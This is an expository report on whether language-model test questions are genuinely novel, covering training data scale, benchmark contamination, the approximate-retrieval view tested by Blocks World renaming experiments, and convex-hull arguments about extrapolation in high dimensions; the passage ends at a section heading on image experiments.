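# Interpolation, extrapolation and whether language model test inputs are genuinely novel

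## Background: finite training text and questions a model has not seen

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text, called its training text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. It answers a question by continuing it. Suppose someone types, "A bakery has 4,817 rolls and packs them in boxes of 36. How many rolls are left over?" A good model will give the correct answer, 29. It is harder to say whether the question was new to the model. The training text may not contain that exact question but may contain the same calculation about eggs and crates. Or perhaps no document divides 4,817 by 36, but many explain how to find a remainder. The question would be new in a much stronger sense if the training text contained no division at all, but every large model in use has learned from text that includes division.

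If the training text contained a question and its answer, a model's correct reply may show only that it can reproduce text. If the training text contained nothing similar, the model must have worked the answer out somehow. Researchers disagree about which case describes most test questions. Some hold that models retrieve approximately, by blending stored material that resembles the prompt. Others reply that, under a strict geometric definition, almost every input to a modern model lies outside its training data.

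### How a model learns from text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Numbers can split just as oddly. The older GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41".

Most current models learn by next-token prediction. The training program takes a stretch of text from the collection, say "The cat is on the", and the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this step across the whole collection. After training, the model produces text by choosing a probable token, adding it to the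 end, and predicting again.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that an objective that rewards good predictions on the training data does not determine what the model will do with other data. With suitable prompts, models reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and they also solve tasks for which the prompt gave few examples or none. Knowing that models can do both is little help in telling which ability produced a particular answer.

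### Stages of training and the size of the collections

"Training data" means all the text used to train a model, which now happens in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and academic papers. For midtraining, the team chose another 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The models then train on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on their size, to get better at handling long documents.

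Post-training follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good example answers to sample requests. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has used a much larger collection than Olmo 3's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company pretrained the smaller of two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion. It then trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and finally trained one model to imitate them all. Some other recent collections are smaller. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, of which the last 4.2 trillion contain a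 higher share of mathematics and code. These counts are only roughly comparable because models split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens using a method that can join several words into one token, and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion by the methods it used for comparison.

Post-training uses far less text than the earlier stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in the middle stages and 37.5 billion in post-training, so post-training made up about a third of one percent of the total. But the post-training data is much more similar to the test questions. It includes synthetic questions that the developers derived from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems similar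 to the one about the rolls. Someone who searched only the web pages for text similar to a test question would miss these.

### Held-out tests and benchmarks

To find out whether a program has learned more than its examples, researchers usually split a data set before training, fit the program on one part and score it on the other. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use MNIST, a collection of pictures of handwritten digits, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. A program that could match only exact copies of the training pictures would fail on the test pictures. But both parts come from the same source, so a good score shows that the program can handle new samples from the training distribution (the probability distribution from which the training data are treated as a sample). It does not show how the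 program would handle other data.

Held-out testing is less reliable for language models. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, scores 96.2 percent on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 78.1 percent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school contest. Benchmark questions and discussions of their solutions circulate on the web, which is also the source of most training text, so researchers cannot assume that a question written for a test is absent from the training data. When test items or their equivalents get into the training data, researchers call it contamination. Millière and Buckner compare a contaminated model to a student who found the answer key online and copied from it.

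SmolLM3 illustrates a milder problem than contamination. GSM8K has official training and test sets, and SmolLM3's developers used the training set, as intended. The test questions can still be strictly held out, but because the model has trained on very similar questions, a high test score would be little evidence that it can solve other kinds of word problems.

### Embeddings

Researchers need a way to measure how similar two questions are. The simplest is to count shared words, but this fails when two people phrase the same problem differently. Much of the work on this subject therefore uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and similar items get similar lists.

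The idea rests on an old observation in linguistics, that words with related meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. A program that learns to predict a word's neighbors ends up giving "age" and "epoch" similar lists, and "coffee" a rather different one. If we treat each list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, we can compare two items by the angle between their arrows. The customary score is the cosine of that angle:

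cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. A score near 1 means the two arrows point in nearly the same direction.

Embeddings lose information, and what they lose depends on the method. Early embeddings gave each word one list of numbers regardless of context, so "bank" had the same list in "river bank" and "savings bank". Averaging the lists of the words in a phrase discards their order, so "a law book" and "a book law" get the same list. Later systems account for context and order, but in most embeddings a question about boxes of 36 is still likely to lie very close to one about boxes of 37, even though the answers differ.

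### The argument at stake

Test scores matter here because people use them to support the argument from unbounded generalization. A lookup table, which pairs each possible input with a stored output, could answer the question about the rolls without computing anything; the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational machine that worked this way in 1981. But if the number of rolls has twelve digits and the box size has three, the question has 810 trillion versions, which is about 25 times the number of tokens in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's pretraining and about 500 times its number of parameters. A model that reliably answers versions picked at random cannot be storing all the answers, so, the argument goes, it must compute them using some internal structure. The argument depends on the premise that the inputs the model answers are not in, or close to, its training data. This novelty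 premise is the step in dispute.

Most of the 810 trillion versions cannot be in the training data, because the data is too small to hold them. They can still be close to the training data in wording, because they differ from one another only in a few digits and a single textbook exercise is worded much like all of them.

### Three uses of the word "interpolation"

Much of the dispute uses the language of interpolation and extrapolation, and writers attach at least three meanings to the first of these words.

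In geometry, the difference between interpolation and extrapolation depends on a point's position. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero and colleagues count a new point as interpolation if it lies inside the hull of the training points or on its boundary, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. Suppose the training data included answers to the question for 4,800 and 4,850 rolls, always with boxes of 36. If we consider only the number of rolls, the question about 4,817 is interpolation and a question about 5,000 is extrapolation. This example uses one number per item. Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about a hundred numbers per item, almost every new point falls outside the hull.

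The definition specifies where an input lies, but not how a program gets from the input to an answer or how hard that is. With boxes of 36, 4,800 rolls leave 12 over and 4,850 leave 26. A program that drew a straight line between those two known cases would put the leftover for 4,817 at about 17, but the right answer is 29. So a question can lie between two training examples even when no simple blend of their answers gives the right one.

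"Interpolation" has another meaning in the theory of neural networks. A model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data with zero error, like a curve that passes through every point on a chart. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this with the geometric sense. The interpolation regime concerns a model's fit to its training data, while this report is about new inputs, so the report does not discuss it further. A language model could hardly reach zero error anyway, because different documents continue the same opening words in different ways and no single prediction can be exactly right for all of them.

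"Interpolation" also has a loose sense, which is working somewhere between known examples, with no particular space or distance in mind. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses the word this way when it grants that memorization can produce "impressive interpolation on similar tasks" but treats this as a lesser achievement than handling structurally novel situations. Millière and Buckner also speak loosely, of interpolating between vectors in the semantic spaces that models acquire, but they suggest it may explain why these systems are often more flexible than systems built on explicit rules. In the rest of this discussion, "interpolation" and "extrapolation" have their geometric sense unless a quoted author plainly means something else, and "approximate retrieval" refers to the blending of stored material that critics usually have in mind.

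### Secret collections and unreadable ones

For most leading models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data contained the question about the rolls or a similar one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points available for information about what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. None of the thirteen adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though part of that drop may reflect stricter criteria and a changed list of companies.

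New laws have changed this only a little. California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" one. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the first disclosures vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed data sets, synthetic data, and material from users and human labelers, but these categories are too broad to show whether a particular question was in the training data. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to disclose little, and xAI is challenging the California law in court as a threat to its trade secrets.

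Some companies let anyone download their models' parameters, but this doesn't help much either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable such releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Ettinger and colleagues describe a problem this causes for research on reinforcement learning, which often starts from models whose earlier training data are unpublished. In some experiments, arbitrary rewards have improved scores as much as correct ones. That can happen when the earlier data contained the test, in which case the experiment reveals little about reinforcement learning.

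A few projects, including Olmo 3, do publish everything, but there is too much text for one person to read. Someone reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than 33,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining text, assuming three words for every four tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a deliberately small corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, which has 3.1 billion words and would still take about seventy years to read at the same pace for eight hours a day. The builders of open collections have not read them either, and *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that outside auditors keep finding things in them that the builders did not report.

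Researchers therefore have to search with software. A program can search an open collection for the exact words of the question about the rolls. To find the version with eggs and crates, it needs a measure of similarity in meaning, and researchers have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

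## The view that language models retrieve approximately from their training data

A model could answer the question about the 4,817 rolls by drawing on training text about eggs, crates and remainders. Some researchers think language models answer nearly every question in roughly this way. If they are right, most test questions are close to the training data in the relevant sense, and the novelty premise is false. But they disagree about whether a model stores strings of words, looser patterns in text, or procedures.

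### What a model stores

The best-known version of this view is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Shmitchell, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and without reference to meaning. A linguistic form is a word or phrase considered apart from what it means. On this account, a model stores strings and statistics about which strings go together. The paper is mainly about the costs and risks of large models and does not specify how the stitching works.

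Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) contrasts them with databases, which index records and return them exactly. A language model keeps no records and reconstructs a continuation word by word from probabilities, so it can produce text that appears in no document and can fail to reproduce a document from its training data. Kambhampati thinks this process accounts for both the apparent creativity of these models and their false statements.

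Kambhampati also calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same n − 1 words in its training text. Kambhampati describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3,001-gram model, since it predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones. It can't literally be using counts, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible runs of 3,000 tokens has more than 14,000 digits, and a table of counts would have no entry for almost any prompt. The model must treat different runs as similar, so on his account it stores something closer to patterns than to strings. Kambhampati does not say how this similarity is measured.

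Kambhampati thinks models can still help with planning. He divides planning into knowing which actions are available and what they do, and putting them in an order where no step interferes with another. Approximate retrieval can supply the knowledge, but people then mistake that knowledge for a complete plan, particularly for something like a wedding, where nobody follows the plan exactly.

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC puzzles, also compares models to databases but thinks they store something more powerful. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* starts from word2vec, a 2013 embedding method. If we take word2vec's list of numbers for "king", subtract the list for "man" and add the list for "woman", the result is close to the list for "queen". The embedding space thus contains a simple operation, changing male to female, that nobody programmed.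 Chollet suggests that large language models contain millions of far more complex operations, which he calls vector programs. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" select a program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs. The database is also continuous, so a prompt can match a point between two stored items and return a blend of them. Users can therefore retrieve more than was put into the database, though some of it will be wrong.

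In Patel's podcast interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet distinguished more sharply between two ways of solving a problem. One is to find the right template in memory, insert new values and run it. The other, when no template is suitable, is to build a new program from pieces of old ones. Chollet thinks language models do the first and that general intelligence requires the second. He called GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, "a memorization benchmark". In his usage, a model that has a general method for finding remainders and uses it to divide 4,817 by 36 is relying on memory, even though it never stored the answer, 29.

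### Mechanisms that could do the retrieving

Research on neural networks offers more precise models of retrieval. Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that really does look things up. They took an ordinary trained model and ran it over its training text again. At every position they saved a pair: the model's internal list of numbers for the preceding text, called the key, and the token that came next, called the value. Their main collection, about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, gave about 103 million pairs. To continue a new text x, the system computes the list f(x) and finds the 1,024 pairs with the nearest keys. Each pair votes for its own token, and near pairs count for more than distant ones:

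p_near(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x)))

The sum runs over the retrieved pairs whose value is the token y, and d is the distance between a key kᵢ and f(x). The system then mixes these votes with the ordinary model's prediction:

p(y | x) = λ p_near(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_model(y | x)

Letting a trained model retrieve similar passages from a store of its training text reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.65 to 16.12 on held-out text, without further training. So retrieval by similarity can help with text that is not in the store. But this is not evidence that ordinary models work this way, because if they did, adding the store should have helped little. The method also relies on the trained model's representations to determine which texts are "near" each other, and some critics object to the retrieval view as a whole because retrieval needs such representations.

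Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked for retrieval inside an ordinary model. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Leaving out some constants, the feed-forward part computes

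FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of numbers at one position. The layer multiplies x with each row of K to score how well x matches that row. The function f turns negative scores into zeros. The layer then multiplies each remaining score by the corresponding row of V and adds up the results. If we call the rows of K keys and the rows of V values, this resembles a lookup that returns a weighted mixture of many entries.

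The team examined 160 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that matched each key best. Human annotators found at least one common pattern for every key. In the lower layers the passages tended to share wording, such as a final word. In the upper layers they tended to share a topic, and the values favored tokens that had followed the matching passages. This supports the idea that models store patterns. However, a typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's combined output had a different top prediction from every individual entry. The formula also describes any feed-forward layer of this kind, including one that helps to add two numbers, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether a model is retrieving.

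Pedro Domingos offered the most general argument, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine keeps its training examples. It predicts the output for a new input by comparing the input with each of them and adding up their contributions. Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks: a program repeatedly nudges the model's parameters, w, in the direction that reduces its error. Suppose the nudges are infinitely small and each one takes all the training examples into account. Then the parameters change at the rate

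dw/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ ∇y(xᵢ)

where y(xᵢ) is the model's output for training example i, ∇y(xᵢ) records how that output changes with each parameter, and Lᵢ′ is how fast the error on the example grows as the output increases. By the chain rule, the output for a new input x changes at the rate

dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

The product ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) acts as a measure of similarity. It is large when changing the parameters to alter the output for xᵢ also alters the output for x. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives Domingos's result:

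y(x) = y₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Here y₀(x) is the output before training, K is the similarity accumulated during training, and aᵢ is a weighted average of −Lᵢ′. So a trained network's output is its output before training plus a contribution from every training example, and examples count for more if they are more similar to the new input, as measured by K.

This result falls well short of proving the retrieval view. Real training uses finite steps and small batches of examples, so the formula is only approximate. The weights aᵢ also depend on the new input, which they do not in an ordinary kernel machine. More importantly, the network determines what counts as similar, and this need not match any human notion of similar wording or meaning. Suppose a model with a single parameter, y = w · x, starts at w = 0 and trains on one example, with input 1 and output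 2. Training moves w to 2, so the model correctly doubles every number. Its answer for 1,000 is 2,000, even though the formula expresses that answer as a contribution from the one training example. The theorem applies equally to models that compute a rule and models that blend stored examples, so it can't show which kind a language model is.

### Blocks World with the names changed

Kambhampati and his group studied behavior instead. He compares the difficulty to one faced by an interviewer who asks why manhole covers are round. Interviewers could once learn something about a candidate's reasoning from the answer, but now they mostly learn whether the candidate has practiced on lists of interview questions. He addressed this by changing the names of things in a problem while keeping its logic the same, so that the problem no longer resembled stored text.

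Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran the test on Blocks World, a standard automated planning exercise in which the task is to rearrange colored blocks into a particular stack. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The team generated 600 problems with three to five blocks, described the rules in each prompt, and checked each plan with a program. Kambhampati gives GPT-4's accuracy as about 30 percent. In the full results, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems, or 35 percent, when the prompt included no worked example.

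In the renamed version, Mystery Blocks World, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", a block on the table has the property "planet", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The rules connecting these terms stay the same. GPT-4 solved 1 of the 600 problems. When random letters and digits replaced the misleading words, GPT-4 solved none. Standard planning programs are unaffected by such changes, and the organizers of a planning competition had renamed terms in the same way in 1998 to check that the entrants were not relying on names.

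GPT-4 did not do much better on the renamed problems when given help. It solved 26 of the 600 with one worked example in the prompt, and 54 with an example that tracked the state of the blocks after every move. Valmeekam and colleagues also took 50 problems of each type that GPT-4 had failed and used a checking program to show it its errors for up to fifteen rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only 5 of the renamed ones. The researchers concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, since changing the names should not affect reasoning.

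The test doesn't quite support that conclusion. GPT-4 clearly depended on the familiar words, but a rule about attacking planets in harmony is harder to follow than one about picking up blocks, and it might hinder even a system that does reason. The team gave 50 people Blocks World problems with the ordinary names, and 39 found a working plan. We don't know how many people would have solved the renamed problems.

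Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of the words more finely. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 problems several times, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time. The model solved 27 with all the original names, 19 with half of them and 16 with none. It attempted every problem, and it failed by writing actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that familiar words help a model apply rules even when the prompt states them in full. With none of the original names, the model still did far better than GPT-4 did in the 2023 test, though the problems and prompts were different.

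### Reasoning models and Kambhampati's present position

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long intermediate text before answering, did better on both versions. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98 percent of the 600 ordinary problems and 53 percent of the renamed ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97 percent and 43 percent. Other language models had also improved by then, but only on the ordinary problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 63 percent of those and less than 1 percent of the renamed ones. The renamed problems had been public for some years by then, so models could have trained on them.

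In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) avoided that problem by generating new tasks. They used eight types of task from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocks World, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a transport problem. The 360 tasks were much harder than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocks World. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects. The table combines these results, which now include a model from 2026, with the earlier ones. Scores can't be compared across the two sets of problems, but the drop within each row is informative.

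| Model | Problems | Original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 Blocks World problems | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 600 Blocks World problems | 63% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 600 Blocks World problems | 97% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 600 Blocks World problems | 98% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 tasks of eight types | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 360 tasks of eight types | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 360 tasks of eight types | 65% | 56% |
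| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 tasks of eight types | 68% | 64% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks with their original names and 231 with random ones. The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 either way. The original names still help, and Gemini wrote considerably more intermediate text without them, but the near-total failure seen in 2023 no longer occurs. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) similarly reports that Gemini 3 Pro found plans close to the shortest possible, both in Blocks World and in a disguised version that presents the blocks as an abstract network. The model did somewhat worse on the disguised version, and the paper attributes this to the unfamiliar presentation.

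Kambhampati has kept his view but adjusted it to cover reasoning models. He and his colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". The program that checks the model's attempts supplies the reasoning, and after enough training the model can produce a good answer without the program. They said in 2025 that it was still unclear whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

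In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati places the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He accepts that they achieve remarkable things, including OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But he doubts that the intermediate text they produce is a record of reasoning. His group found that training a model on incorrect or irrelevant intermediate text did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. He compares the text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, telling the magazine that the model reasons as a human would. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the intermediate text behind its proof, so outsiders can't check Bubeck's claim against the original.

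Kambhampati's evidence about intermediate text is more relevant to whether we should trust a model's account of its own work than to whether the model is retrieving from its training data. A model might compute an answer internally while writing something irrelevant, or it might retrieve a valid argument.

### Context-directed extrapolation

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose a middle position called context-directed extrapolation. In training, a model acquires expectations about many kinds of text and task. The prompt then directs it to the relevant expectations, and the model extends them to the case at hand. By "extrapolation" they mean using a relationship observed in known data to make estimates beyond that data, a definition that does not involve convex hulls.

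Their main example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A language model will answer 12, because the earlier sums follow the rule a + b + 1. They argue that a stochastic parrot would answer 11, the usual continuation of "8 + 3 =". This is a good objection to the idea that models copy the most common continuation of the last few words. It is less effective against Kambhampati, who thinks that models predict from the whole prompt, because 12 may well be the most probable continuation after two incorrect sums that follow the same rule.

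Other evidence suggests that models can apply a pattern to content they did not see in training, but that familiarity with the content still matters. If a prompt contains a random token A followed by a random token B, and A appears again later, models tend to continue with B, although they cannot have memorized a random pair. They do this less reliably when the tokens are rare in the training data. Models can also learn from a few examples in the prompt to label favorable film reviews "negative" and unfavorable ones "positive".

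Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues think that this ability is limited. They borrow a scale from educational theory on which "understanding" includes explaining and classifying familiar things, while "applying" means using knowledge on new material without being shown how. A student who can pick out familiar English verbs understands what a verb is, while a linguist who works out which words are verbs in an undescribed language is applying that knowledge. They place language models at the level of understanding, partly because GPT-4 failed on the renamed Blocks World. The newer results weaken their case considerably. The two worked examples in each of Corrêa and colleagues' prompts came from other types of task, so they did not show the model how to solve the one it faced.

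They also say that a test could prove them wrong only if the model's success is unlikely to come from memory, given its training data, and can't be explained by context-directed extrapolation. The first condition is reasonable, but the second is hard to meet. Every prompt provides some context, and they set no limit on how far a model can extend what it learned, so a defender could describe almost any success as extrapolation.

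### What would refute the retrieval view

If the retrieval view means that models store only strings, it is specific enough to test, and it is false. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 newly generated tasks whose actions and objects had random names, and no document contains the solutions to such tasks.

Patterns are harder to rule out. A model that relies on patterns in wording should do badly when the wording becomes meaningless. GPT-4 did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Gemini may have recognized the tasks by their structure, and there is some evidence that it did. In its intermediate text, it regularly identified four of the eight types of task, including Blocks World and Sokoban, despite the random names. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen more on the four types it never identified. Instead, it solved 7 fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the types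 it identified and from 141 to 134 on the others. This is not conclusive, because all eight types date from 2023 or earlier and Gemini may have used resemblances that don't appear in its intermediate text. But to explain its results by patterns, a defender of this view now has to mean patterns that don't depend on any of the names in the problem.

If models store procedures, as Chollet proposes, the results on the renamed tasks are compatible with the retrieval view. Gemini often solved Blocks World tasks by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, a well-known method that could easily come from the training data. But a model that carries out a method over hundreds of steps, keeping track of where things are, is computing its answer, which is the conclusion of the argument from unbounded generalization. A critic who says that the model merely retrieved the procedure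 accepts that conclusion and disputes where the procedure came from.

Chollet's version still rules out a language model building a new procedure when none of its stored ones will work. He told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly novel relative to its training data. But he also thinks people build new procedures out of pieces of old ones. If the pieces can be as small as a single step of algebra, a model could produce an original proof and still count as retrieving, and the view would rule out nothing. The view needs a limit on the size of the pieces or on how a model can combine them.

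Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, show how much recombination alone can achieve. They consider written solutions in which each token depends only on the few before it. These are like routes through a road network, where each link is a permissible next token. A model that has learned every link can follow routes it has never seen, including routes longer than any in its training data. They prove that the expected number of randomly chosen examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the routes is at most the number of links divided by ε. There can be vastly fewer links than routes. In one experiment, small transformers learned more than 95 percent of the routes after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them.

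A further experiment found the kind of limit to expect if the retrieval view is right. The team disguised the solutions by swapping tokens according to a fixed scheme, with different swaps every few positions. The underlying network was the same, but a single link now looked different depending on where it occurred. A model that discovered the scheme would have needed no more examples than before, but the number these transformers needed grew with the number of links that looked different. They could combine familiar steps into an enormous number of new solutions, but only after seeing each step in the form in which it appeared.

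## The view that in high dimensions almost every input is an extrapolation

The retrieval view is most natural if a new question falls between stored ones, so that a model can blend their answers. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in more than about a hundred dimensions this almost never happens, because practically every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. If the same is true of language, almost every question would be an extrapolation. Whether that supports the novelty premise depends on how much we can learn about a question from where its point lies relative to the hull.

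### The convex hull and a test for membership

A point z lies in the convex hull of N training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, describe a practical test for whether a point is inside a hull. Finding all the faces of a hull in many dimensions is too hard for a computer, but linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find suitable weights for a single point fairly easily. The point is inside the hull if and only if such weights exist.

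Equivalently, a point is outside the hull exactly when it goes further than every training point in some direction. Suppose the data give the height and weight of a thousand people. A new person who is neither the tallest nor the lightest can still be outside the hull if they are lighter for their height than everyone in the data, because being light for one's height is a direction that combines the two measurements. Few new people exceed everyone in the data in any direction when there are only two measurements, but with hundreds of measurements there are so many directions that nearly everyone does so in at least one.

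### How many points it takes to surround a new one

Balestriero and colleagues support their claim with a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. Suppose we draw N training points uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball, then draw one more the same way. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, the theorem says that as d grows, the chance that the new point falls inside the hull tends to 0 if N is smaller than 2^(d/2)/d, and tends to 1 if N is larger. This threshold is about 1,100 points in 30 dimensions, about 10^13 in 100 dimensions, and about 10^74 in 512 dimensions.

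The first half of this statement is right, but the second half is wrong. Bárány and Füredi asked whether any point in a sample lies inside the hull of the others. With fewer than roughly 2^(d/2) points, probably none does, and so a new point will probably be outside too. With many more, probably at least one does. But one point inside the hull doesn't mean that most points are. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out how much of the ball the hull fills, which is the same as the chance that a new point falls inside. For large d it is close to

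exp(−(d/2) · N^(−2/d))

Setting this to one half shows that an even chance of interpolation requires far more points than the threshold in the 2021 paper.

| Dimensions | 2^(d/2)/d | Points for an even chance of falling inside |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1,100 | about 10^20 |
| 100 | about 10^13 | about 10^93 |
| 512 | about 10^74 | about 10^657 |

Both formulas describe the limit as the number of dimensions grows to infinity. They don't give the approximation error at 30 or 100 dimensions, so the figures show only the scale of the problem.

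The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. If each token were a point in 100 dimensions, the 2021 version of the theorem would suggest that a new point probably falls inside the hull. Under the corrected formula, the chance is about two in a trillion.

These numbers are extreme because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 5 percent leaves only 0.6 percent of its volume. A random point in the ball is almost certainly near the surface, where it can easily lie beyond the sample in some direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) had already used the same definition and argued for this reason that generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation, even when the new data come from the same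 source as the training data.

### Curved surfaces and flat spaces

Real data do not fill a ball evenly. A photograph may consist of 150,000 numbers, but most combinations of that many numbers look like static. Real photographs differ in fewer ways, such as the objects in them, the angle and the light. Researchers often picture such data as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. It might seem, then, that new photographs would fall inside the hull after all.

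This does not work, because a convex hull consists of straight-line averages of the training points, and a curved surface bends away from them. If the training points lie along a straight wire, their hull is the stretch of wire between the two outermost points, and any new point on that stretch is inside the hull. If the wire is bent into a circle, every average of different points on it falls in the space the circle encloses rather than on the wire. A new point on the wire is therefore outside the hull however many training points there are, even though the wire still has only one dimension.

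The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data: a line for the straight wire, a plane for the circle, and all three dimensions for a coil. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data, estimating the chance of interpolation from 500,000 trials. They report that when the points lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through more and more dimensions, the sample had to grow exponentially with the dimension of the flat space to keep that chance constant. When the data stayed in a four-dimensional flat space, adding dimensions around it did not change the sample size needed.

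We don't need the theorem when there are fewer training points than dimensions. A thousand points span at most a 999-dimensional flat space, so in any space with more dimensions their hull has no volume, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness has none. Barbiero and colleagues note that a new point will then almost never land in the hull, and they consider the hull useless here.

### Experiments with images

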